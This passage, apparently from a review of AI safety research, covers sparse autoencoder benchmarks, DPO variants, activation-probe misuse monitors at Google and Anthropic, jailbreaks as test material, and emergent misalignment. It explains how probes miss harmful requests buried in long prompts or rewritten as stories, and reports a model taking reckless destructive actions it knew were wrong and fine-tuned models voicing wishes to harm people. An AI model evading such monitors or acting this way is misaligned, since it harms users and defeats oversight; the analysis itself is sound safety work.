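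Reconstructions from all four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true patterns, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version of the test, where every pattern was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the patterns and the others recovered almost none.

The four designs looked equally good by explained variance, but TopK, the oldest, found about five times as many true patterns as the others. The newer designs may have other advantages, and the features in this test appeared independently of each other, which real features probably don't. Still, the result shows how a field could publish several improvements on a substitute measure without getting closer to its goal.

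Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with versions they had prevented from learning properly. One version, which had to keep each feature's pattern close to a random starting point, explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE (0.79 against 0.85). The restricted versions also came close on how easily a language model could describe the features (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). They did about as well at editing facts in the model by changing features (0.73 against 0.72).

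However, the "close to random" rule let each pattern turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, so learning could still account for about a third of the pattern's squared length. When the researchers fixed the patterns completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Ordinary training therefore does achieve something, although fixed patterns detected concepts as well as trained ones in at least one setting. Korznikov and colleagues say their work is a criticism of the measures and not a verdict against SAEs.

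*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs, and found more problems with the measures. On some settings of two tests, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. The paper also compared four close variants of one design, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably separated the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine other scores, each round of training produced a different winner. A researcher who ran such a test once could easily have published a chance result as an improvement.

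Kantamneni and colleagues found little use for SAEs, but the test based on their 113 tasks was the most reliable one that Chanin examined. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% when Chanin repeated it on the same SAE, though it still did not reliably separate close variants. The test gives SAE researchers a better way to measure progress, and they now use it to report their own results, as in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

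### Where sparse autoencoders do better

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from cases where the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted to detect or change. With labelled examples of that concept, a linear probe can learn it directly, whereas an SAE has already lost some of the information. They think SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for.

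Their best evidence is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical summaries of the headlines, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. This gave them hypotheses of the form "headlines that mention this get more clicks". They compared the results with several alternatives, including the same procedure without an SAE, asking a language model for ideas, and older methods that look for common topics or phrases. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful.

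This is a win over real baselines on a useful task. An unreliable feature also does less damage here than in the detection tests, because researchers can check each concept the SAE suggests. They can label the headlines for that concept directly and discard the hypothesis if it doesn't predict clicks.

In another example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes rhymes. The model had written a line ending in "grab it" and then wrote one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before it began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers then changed the features to confirm this. Peng and colleagues don't mention a comparison with simpler methods, so the study shows that such tools can lead to a discovery but leaves open whether a simpler method would have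 led to the same one.

Some discoveries bear more directly on safety. In another study, Movva and colleagues used SAEs to examine the human judgements that developers use to train chatbots. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer would want to know this before training on the data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Nanda co-wrote, uses SAEs to look for differences between models. One of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 anticipates a user's needs, or offers to refine its answer, more often than a rival model.

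Some newer results on known concepts are also positive. Peng and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs did better than the alternatives at steering language models and at removing concepts from image generators, and were sometimes more efficient.

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing the results, so it's not surprising that it fits them. Movva also co-wrote both the argument and the headline study. A stronger test would hide problems in models and data, then have separate teams search for them with SAEs and with simpler tools. Evidence of this kind is mixed. Marks, an Anthropic researcher, says that in an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise used SAEs to find faults in two datasets, then found that a linear probe could reveal the same faults.

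### What does losing to a linear probe show?

Sam Marks and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, debated the harmful-request test soon after it appeared. Marks's first objection was that the test didn't measure what SAEs are supposed to do. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into concepts might not give a better classifier, because there is no strong reason why a classifier that uses only a few concepts should work better on new prompts. Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should do better.

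Another commenter added that the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the test data. An SAE that found the model's concept accurately would then score worse than a probe trained on the testers' concept. The commenter suggested testing SAEs on how well they predict the model's behavior, such as whether it is about to refuse, since the model's own concepts should matter more for that task.

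Nanda replied that this test was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several practical tests had failed, SAEs had shown other defects, and the successes were few. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". People also care about detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the probe, but the size of the gap suggested they had missed the relevant concept. He agreed that researchers could choose much better tasks.

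They also disagreed about how widely the result applies. Marks argued that a linear probe used only to sort prompts isn't an interpretability method, because nobody tries to understand what it has learned. If such a probe can do the task, the task didn't require interpretability, and the result should lower our opinion of the whole field rather than of SAEs in particular. Marks treated the dataset faults differently because researchers did examine what the probe responded to, so the credit goes to another interpretability method instead of SAEs.

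Whoever is right, there is little reason to fund another SAE paper on detecting harmful requests, because the simple probe already works. But the answer affects what to fund instead. If the problem is specific to SAEs, a different interpretability method might be worth trying on the same task. If Marks is right, that would probably be a waste too, and it would be better to look for tasks that simple methods can't do.

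Marks suggested that those tasks might be ones where it is hard to get the labelled examples a probe needs to separate the thing to detect from everything else. For instance, one model might tell people what it believes, while another tells them what they want to hear. If both models give the same answers in all the available data, no label can separate them, but someone who could read their internal concepts might. Marks thought most of interpretability's value lies in cases like this, and only about 35% in discovering unexpected problems. A commenter doubted such cases would be common, because a team with enough time to do interpretability could usually create the missing examples.

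Marks's own demonstration is also somewhat weaker evidence than it first seemed. He and his colleagues had used SAE features to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of people's professions, without using gender labels. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones, though he still believed the argument was sound.

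### Many variants of one training method

SAE research is unusual in lacking an agreed measure of success. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has plenty of measures, and the same question arises about its many variants. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Developers used to train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot by trial and error to satisfy it. DPO replaces both steps with a single formula. Training minimises

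−log σ(β[log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

where y₁ is the better answer and y₂ the worse one. π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to each pair. The result gets smaller as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

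A researcher can create a new variant by changing this formula and little else. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared plain DPO with 19 variants on a small model, training each version five times on school mathematics problems. Plain DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. Eleven variants did better and eight did worse, but none was statistically significantly better. The best, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher, which missed the strict threshold Li used to account for the many comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

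The study is weaker evidence than it first appears. Plain DPO's results varied by about 2.3 points between runs, so with only five runs per method, the test would usually have missed a true gain of two or three points. Because of a software fault, changing the random seed had no effect on the final training loss of 12 of the 20 methods, which makes the measured variation less trustworthy. Li also used each method's published default settings instead of tuning them separately. The ranking changed with model size, too. On a model about five times larger, SimPO beat plain DPO by 2 points and came first among the five methods tested.

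*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tuned eight methods equally, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. In summarising online posts, seven methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries, and the eighth, ASFT, won 87%. ASFT originally had no adjustable β, and adding one raised its score by 43 points, many times the largest difference between the tuned methods. Researchers who tuned their own method but not its rivals could therefore have reported a very large gain.

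Some differences survived on harder tasks with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, where methods that compare the two answers with each other generally beat those that score each answer separately. But plain DPO already compares the two. Gorbatovski and colleagues write in their introduction that every variant did about as well as DPO or worse. That is slightly too harsh, since ORPO did best overall on the 8-billion-parameter model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also found that different variants did well on different tests and starting models.

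This resembles the fading topic, in which a valuable first paper is followed by many that add little. A new formula now probably matters less than better data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that the choice among these methods matters far less than the starting model and the data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) changed only the training examples used with DPO, and found that a smaller, carefully chosen set beat larger ones on a range of tests. However, the comparisons by Li and by Gorbatovski and colleagues mostly measured mathematics, summaries and general helpfulness, so they could have missed a variant that made models safer without making them more helpful.

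## Has the work changed how AI companies test and protect their models?

An AI company that has to stop people from misusing its model gains nothing by adopting a method that doesn't work, so its use of a research result is better evidence of the result's value than a citation in another paper. But companies can use a result to different degrees, and each degree would show up in a different kind of public document.

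| What the company does | Where it would show | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the result | The reference list of a company paper | Whether anyone at the company used it |
| Reproduces it | A company paper that gives its own results for the method | Whether the method was worth keeping |
| Uses it to test a model before release | A system card, the report a company publishes on a new model's abilities and risks | Whether the test changed any decision |
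| Runs it in a product | A system card or paper stating that the method screens users' requests, ideally with dates and error rates | Whether another method would have done as well |

Some uses fall between the last two levels. A company may run a safeguard on real requests without letting it affect the answers (a shadow deployment). It may also let the safeguard alert staff but not yet block anything.

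Activation probes, the simple classifiers that beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, have reached the last level at two companies. Their history is unusually easy to trace because both companies published papers that credit earlier work.

### How the Gemini probes work

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers report that their findings informed the probes Google runs on public versions of Gemini, its main AI model, though those probes may differ from the design they tested.

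Cost is the main reason to use a probe. A company could have a second language model read every request, but if the second model is as capable as the first, this might double the bill. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. The simplest version scores each token (a word or part of a word) and takes the average:

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j, w is the probe's list of learned weights, and w·xⱼ is the weighted total for that token. The monitor flags the request if

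σ(f + b) > τ

where b is a learned constant, σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold that the company has chosen.

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −0.5. The average is 0.6 in a prompt of 50 tokens but about −0.45 in a prompt of 1,000, so an attacker could hide the same request in harmless text. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

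An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens to count:

f = [exp(q·x₁)(v·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ)(v·xₙ)] / [exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ)]

The learned list v gives each token a score, as w did before, and q determines how much weight that score gets. This still isn't enough for very long prompts, because the small weights on a million harmless tokens add up. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. In the example above, the window with the ten harmful tokens averages 5 however long the prompt is. A single harmless token that scored 5 would raise its window only to about 0.05 if the tokens had equal weight.

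### What the probes caught and missed

The table compares three probes with two Gemini models instructed to look for cyberattacks. The attention probe and the chosen design both pass the activations through a small neural network first.

| Classifier | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (average) | 6.2% | 99% | 48% | 0.5% |
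| Attention probe | 3.5% | 88% | 43% | 0.0% |
| Chosen design (windows) | 2.6% | 3% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 6% | 21% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 13% | 34% | 0.2% |

The overall error looks small beside some of the other columns because it counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of everything else. It will flag 90 attacks and about 5,000 ordinary requests, so a company that blocked every flagged request would mostly be blocking legitimate customers.

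A cascade reduces this problem by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the rest to a language model:

- If the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, τ₁, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above an upper threshold, τ₂, the cascade classifies it as an attack.
- If it falls between them, the language model decides.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe costs next to nothing, this implies that Flash processed only about 2% of the text. When the probe passed 8% of requests to Flash, the cascade also had lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap for most of the versions they compared, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

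The chosen probe still missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, in which another model had disguised each malicious request as a story or something similar. That was only slightly fewer than the plain linear probe missed. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also studied only what users send, not what the model answers, and used activations from a single layer.

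### Who contributed to the design

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a neural network holds. Researchers later used probes to detect harmful or deceptive behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues built the first attention probe in 2025. Shabalin and Belrose then gave it several sets of query and value vectors, and McKenzie and colleagues proposed using the highest average over short windows. Viola and Jones had already used a cascade in 2001 to find objects in images quickly.

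Kantamneni and colleagues built the attention probe for a paper on sparse autoencoders, as a stronger baseline that more than halved the autoencoders' apparent wins. They did the work in MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS names Joshua Engels as its fellow on the paper.

One critical paper on sparse autoencoders contributed more to this safeguard than the many papers that proposed new versions of them. Those many papers did supply the claims it tested, and without them the attention probe might not have been built that year. But the useful part was building a strong baseline, which researchers could have done for any method.

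Engels went on to co-write the Gemini paper with Neel Nanda, who was the senior author of the earlier paper and already led a team at Google DeepMind. Google may have adopted the idea because the people who had it were working on Gemini, so its adoption doesn't show that the company searches the literature for good methods.

A citation can mislead even when it comes from a company that uses probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites Kantamneni and colleagues as an example of building classifiers from sparse autoencoder features. Kantamneni and colleagues did build such classifiers, but their main finding was that these gave no consistent advantage.

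### How many papers did the safeguard need?

The Gemini paper cites 13 papers and posts on probes or on monitoring with them, nine of them from 2025. It tested components from about six of the 13 and cites the others as background or for related results. Nobody seems to have counted all the work on probes, so there is no proper total to compare this with. The conference count for all of interpretability was about 417 papers in 2025. Nine is about 2% of that, but the comparison is rough because interpretability covers much more than probes and some of the nine were never conference papers.

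Even with a reliable total, the share of papers cited would be hard to interpret. The Gemini team may have learned which designs to avoid from papers it didn't cite, and some papers it cited may have added nothing, since authors list related work partly out of courtesy.

Going from the linear probe to the attention probe (with its small neural network) cut the overall error by 2.7 percentage points, and adding windows cut it by only another 0.9. But adding windows also reduced the share of long attacks missed from 88% to 3%, so the later paper on windows was very valuable for a product that accepts very long prompts. Ranking these papers by their effect on average error would have understated its value.

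### Anthropic's path from experiment to product

Anthropic developed a similar safeguard in a different way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a defence that used two separate language models as classifiers, one for users' requests and one for the model's answers. The defence was hard to break, but it added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for savings later in 2025. Their best cheap probe kept a moving average of the token scores:

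mₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5mₜ₋₁

where sₜ is the score at token t, and the highest value of m decides the case. This is another answer to the problem of long prompts, because a burst of harmful tokens raises m wherever it occurs. The probe did about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the main model's computing cost. As the first stage of a cascade, it cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The researchers warned that nobody had yet attacked the probes directly.

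Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then paid testers to look for ways to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| Defence | Cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
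| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

With the probe, the defence used about one-eighth as much compute as the cascade in the third row. The paper's headline figure is a fortyfold reduction, but that is relative to the second row and includes savings from newer models and better engineering.

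It is less clear that the probe strengthened the defence. Even if the final system had been exactly as weak as the one before it, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found at most one serious weakness about half the time. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the small classifiers did when used alone, and the final system refused slightly more ordinary traffic than the two before it.

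The last row's figures for cost and refusals come from a December 2025 shadow deployment on traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage.

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but limited access to a small group of approved partners. According to *Section 3*, a third party's summary of part of the model's system card, Anthropic used probes to monitor how these partners used the model for cybersecurity. By June the company was also using probes to help block requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which was available to anyone, describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and sends anything suspicious to a language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. If it does, a weaker model usually answers instead.

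This is the strongest kind of uptake, and it may have affected what the company released. Anthropic says its new safeguards, including the cyber classifiers, made it possible to release Fable 5 safely for general use. The same arrangement was still in place three months later, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. By then it raised fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, though the company accepted that it would still block some harmless work.

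Other companies are following. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for a model made by Reflection AI. They used a training method from Anthropic's paper and tested the kind of attention that Google had used, but chose a different design that updates a small memory at each token. Their probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, when thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. Part of this gap may arise because the probe was trained on labels from the same procedure that supplied the correct answers for the test.

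Alfano and colleagues say probes are not yet widely adopted. They blame limited accuracy, uncertainty about which part of a conversation is harmful, and the difficulty of adding probes to the software that runs language models. In their own system, running the probe on its own extra graphics processor reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%.

### Looking inside models before release

At least one company now also uses interpretability to test its models. Before releasing Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, Anthropic monitored the model's activations for things it didn't put into words, such as awareness that it was misbehaving or being tested. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its internal activity indicated it knew these actions were wrong.

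A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore tried suppressing the model's internal signs of this awareness to see what changed. It also used steering to make tests seem more realistic to the model. Anthropic thought that awareness of testing probably hadn't undermined its overall conclusions, because of these results, because staff had seen little alarming behaviour in early use, and because some of the tests took place in real company code.

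Interpretability therefore affected how much Anthropic trusted its other tests, but there is less evidence that it changed any decisions. The company rated the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as very low, the same as for its previous models. In August it raised that rating to low. It had been studying the models' internal activity for months by then, but it attributes the change to what the models did in incidents during cybersecurity tests.

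These audits are also harder to trace to particular papers, because system cards mostly report results rather than crediting each method as research papers do. The most visible methods are activation monitoring and steering, which are simpler than much of what interpretability researchers publish. A company's testing can therefore include only a few methods from a topic with hundreds of papers a year.

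### Published attacks as test material

Companies use jailbreak research too, mostly as a source of attacks to defend against. The original Constitutional Classifiers paper names two published methods that its output classifier can stop. One is GCG, the early automated attack that researchers still use to test defences. The other is many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

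Google's tests suggest that such published attacks become less useful as defences improve. When Kramár and colleagues applied a list of known jailbreaks to their malicious requests, the chosen probe missed 2.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. On the freshly rewritten requests, the probe missed 42% and Gemini missed 21%. The researchers had first tried producing those rewrites with a more complicated method based on PAIR, a published attack in which one model keeps revising an attack in response to feedback. It did no better than asking a model to rewrite each request once.

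Alfano and colleagues used PAIR and other published attacks to generate conversations for training their probe. They also built an automated attacker that chooses its own tactics, and compared it with PAIR on 100 harmful goals. The new attacker succeeded on half of the goals with 30 queries per goal, while PAIR needed 131. With 256 queries per goal, the new attacker succeeded on 84% of the goals and PAIR on 54%.

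All the attacks these papers name date from 2024 or earlier. This fits Javier Rando's complaint that the later variants add little, since engineers could train and test defences with a few older methods. The support is weak because three papers are a small sample and companies have a reason not to advertise which new attacks worry them. But if recent variants had exposed important new failures, the people building defences would have wanted to include them.

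### What uptake rewards

Companies adopt a method when its benefit to them justifies the cost, and that benefit can differ from the method's value to everyone else. For example, Anthropic built a single classifier that read requests and answers together. Attempts to get past it exposed roughly half as many serious weaknesses as attempts on the earlier pair of classifiers, but it cost 50% more to run. Much of the subsequent work went into reducing that cost. An equally valuable method might never have been used if nobody could make it cheap enough.

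Probes are also practical to use in a product because they work alongside a finished model. Engineers can replace a probe without retraining the model, and probes add almost no delay. A safety method that made a model slightly less helpful for every customer would need much stronger evidence. Research on harms to outsiders is also less likely to change company practice, for the same reasons that companies publish little about those harms.

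The effect is the opposite for misuse that could embarrass a company or delay a release. Fable 5's cyber safeguard let Anthropic sell a model it might otherwise have withheld from the public. The probes could therefore have given more people access to a powerful model, including some who will find ways around the safeguard. We can't tell from these documents whether the public is safer overall, because that depends on what would have happened without the probes.

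Public records also miss some uses. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wouldn't give the true cost of their methods because that would reveal confidential details of Anthropic's models. A company may stay quiet about a safeguard so that attackers can't study it, or use a published idea without remembering its source. If a topic never appears in a system card, that is some evidence that it isn't useful to companies today, but a confirmed deployment is much stronger evidence that a topic is useful.

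### Would the companies have found the methods themselves?

A deployed method shows that an idea was useful, but not that the company needed someone else's paper to come up with it. If Google's engineers would have built the same probe a month later without the earlier work, it saved them a month.

Several signs suggest that the recent steps were replaceable. Anthropic reached deployment without attention probes, using linear probes that read every layer of the model. Google could have kept the attention probe and trained it on very long prompts, which gave an overall error of 2.4%, slightly better than the chosen design, but required 22 times as much compute for training. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, starting with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology. Companies with this much traffic have an obvious reason to look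 for a first filter that uses little compute, and would probably have found one anyway.

Google's paper includes something close to a direct test of whether an automated search can improve probes. Kramár and colleagues gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance. Two of its designs used the highest token scores instead of an average, much as the human researchers' designs did. So an automated search could find the later improvements once it had an attention probe to start from and a score to optimise.

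The search was less impressive than it sounds, because some of its apparent progress came from lucky runs and people had to keep closing loopholes in the test. It also started from the attention probe, so it can't show whether a company would have invented that probe on its own. But it suggests that publishing another small variation on a probe is becoming less valuable, at least where a computer can score the result. The linear probe would have been harder to do without, because nearly all the later work builds on it, though it is simple enough that someone else might have thought of it.

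### Starting from successes

The trace began with a working safeguard and went back to the papers behind it, so any topic with even one success will look useful. Suppose two topics each contributed ten papers to a deployed safeguard, but one has 20 papers in total and the other has 1,000. Half the papers on the first topic led to something, compared with 1% on the second, yet a backward trace would list ten papers for each. The trace has the same problem as paper counts, because it shows what the successful papers achieved but not the effort spent on the rest.

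A forward trace would be more informative. Someone could randomly pick 100 papers from 2023 on each of three topics (probes, sparse autoencoders and jailbreaks) and search for each paper in company papers and system cards from the following three years. They would need to read how the company used the paper, since a citation alone could mean as little as the one to Kantamneni and colleagues. They could then compare topics by the share of papers that reached each level. Comparing early papers with late ones would come closer to measuring marginal value, provided that companies had the same number of years to use both.

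Three years might still be too short. Alain and Bengio's probes took about ten years to reach Gemini, and in 2016 no public chatbot built on a large language model existed for them to protect. Someone who traced the use of probes only up to 2020 would have found no deployed safeguard and might have considered the topic purely academic.

The delay could be longer for work on problems that today's products don't have. AI control, for instance, began as protection against the model itself. The Gemini paper cites it for proposing ways to combine human reviewers with monitors that use different amounts of compute, and describes a similar arrangement now used against malicious customers. Theories of what agents are may never give engineers anything to install, but they could still help people decide which systems to build. The lack of uptake so far is very weak evidence about the value of such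 work.

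## How much are replication and training worth?

A paper that only confirms someone else's result, or that mainly taught its author to do research, would look low in value by most of the evidence discussed so far. People who defend work on crowded topics often point to replication and training, so it matters how much each is worth.

### What a repeated result adds

Suppose an effect has an even chance of being real before anyone tests for it. A study detects a real effect 80% of the time (its power) and reports an effect that isn't there 5% of the time (its false-positive rate). By Bayes' rule, each positive result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by

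power / false-positive rate = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

One positive result raises the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. The middle column of the table continues the calculation for further independent studies.

| Positive results | Confidence with honest reporting | Confidence with selective reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 94% | 67% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 89% |

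In the last column, selective reporting has raised the false-positive rate to 40%. That doesn't take fraud. A researcher who tries ten independent versions of a test on an effect that doesn't exist has a 40% chance of at least one positive result. If only that version gets into the paper, each positive result merely doubles the odds, and readers need four of them to learn as much as they would from one honest study. (Ten tries would also catch more real effects, but even a study that caught all of them would multiply the odds by only 2.5.)

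With honest reporting, the first replication cuts the chance of error from 6% to 0.4%, leaving almost nothing for a second to correct. An honest replication is worth more when the original paper reported its results selectively. In that case, readers' confidence in the result starts at 67%, then rises to 97% if the replication succeeds or falls to about 30% if it fails. Another selective paper would raise their confidence only to 80%, and if it failed, they might never hear of it.

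Studies are rarely independent. Five teams that train models on the same flawed data may all see the same effect and all be wrong about its cause, so a replication is more informative if it changes the model, the data or the measure. Shared code also helps, because a failed replication is then harder to blame on mistakes in reimplementing the experiment. Readers also need researchers to publish failed replications. The best sign that a topic's replications are useful is that people have changed their conclusions because of them.

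### Emergent misalignment and its follow-ups

Emergent misalignment is a recent topic with enough follow-up papers to look for these signs. It occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after training models to write code with security holes. Some of the models then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including answers that expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational.

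The main test used only eight questions, which the original team chose after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, 6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 20% on the eight. The team published both figures, so nobody was misled, but 6% is the better estimate.

In the largest replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (May 2026), Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, using the same kind of fine-tuning as the original study. They replaced the eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model score each completion from 0 to 10. Because any extra training can make a model somewhat less safe, they also trained a second copy of each open model on secure code and took the difference between the two copies as the effect of the insecure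 code.

GPT-4o became more misaligned on all six of Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, with the largest rise on deception (23 percentage points). The open models were less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each one twice with different random seeds, and only two models showed a statistically significant effect both times.

| Model | Parameters | Extra misalignment, first run | Extra misalignment, second run |
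|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The paper's main claim is that the effect is far from universal, with 2 of 12 models affected. That count depends heavily on the significance threshold. Llama's first run missed it with a difference of 0.99, while Qwen3-235B passed with 1.02. Five models showed the effect at least once, in seven runs altogether, whereas chance alone would produce only about one significant result in 24 runs. A fairer summary is that the effect is real in several models and unreliable in most.

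Other teams also got weak results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson in which well under 1% of open models' answers were misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that their susceptibility spanned almost the full scale it used. Two of the eight had lost more than five percentage points of general ability, so some of their bad answers may come from that loss rather than from misalignment.

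### Why does it happen?

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to overtraining. They saved copies of each model during training and found that most had nearly mastered the task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, when it was still no more misaligned than its secure counterpart. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided a significant effect while keeping at least 90% of the skill. But in three of the seven, the last safe point came at step 28 or later, so "overtrained" fits those runs less well. Stopping early may also hide the problem in some models, since the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under hostile prompts.

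They also found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67, and that the effect was consistent only above 200 billion parameters. This can't be a general threshold, because one of the clearest original cases was a model with 32 billion. The training data also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work by Chua and colleagues in which bad medical advice made about 42% of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, while insecure code had no effect on the same model.

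Another explanation, stated in the title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, is that the training brings out a character the model could already play. But the evidence from inside the models is unsettled. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of the effect.

The same paper also corrects one of its own early results. Its first experiments suggested that a handful of well-behaved examples could fix a misaligned model almost immediately. But the good and bad examples differed in length, which explained most of the apparent fix. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A developer who relied on the first result might have thought misalignment was much easier to fix than it is.

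This topic does well on the signs listed earlier. Researchers tried new models and new kinds of data, published their failures, described their methods in enough detail for others to copy, and changed the conclusion. In early 2025 it looked as if a little bad training data might corrupt any model. By late 2026 the evidence suggested that this happened in some models, with some data, and often late in training, and developers had a precaution that took few resources to try.

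Only a few of the papers did this work, though. Most of the more than a dozen follow-ups that Schreiber and Goldstein discuss propose a new trigger, mechanism or remedy. They say that researchers had tested each earlier remedy on at most two models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, a range where insecure code rarely has a consistent effect. Some of those remedies may therefore have had little effect to correct, although the medical result shows that other data can affect smaller models.

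Another demonstration that training GPT-4o on insecure code corrupts it would now be close to worthless, like the third positive result in the table. The odds that the effect occurs in a new kind of model are less certain, perhaps near even, so a paper testing that could change them a lot. Researchers in a crowded topic can keep producing useful replications for years if they keep moving to questions whose answers people don't yet know.

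### A proposed rule for safety claims

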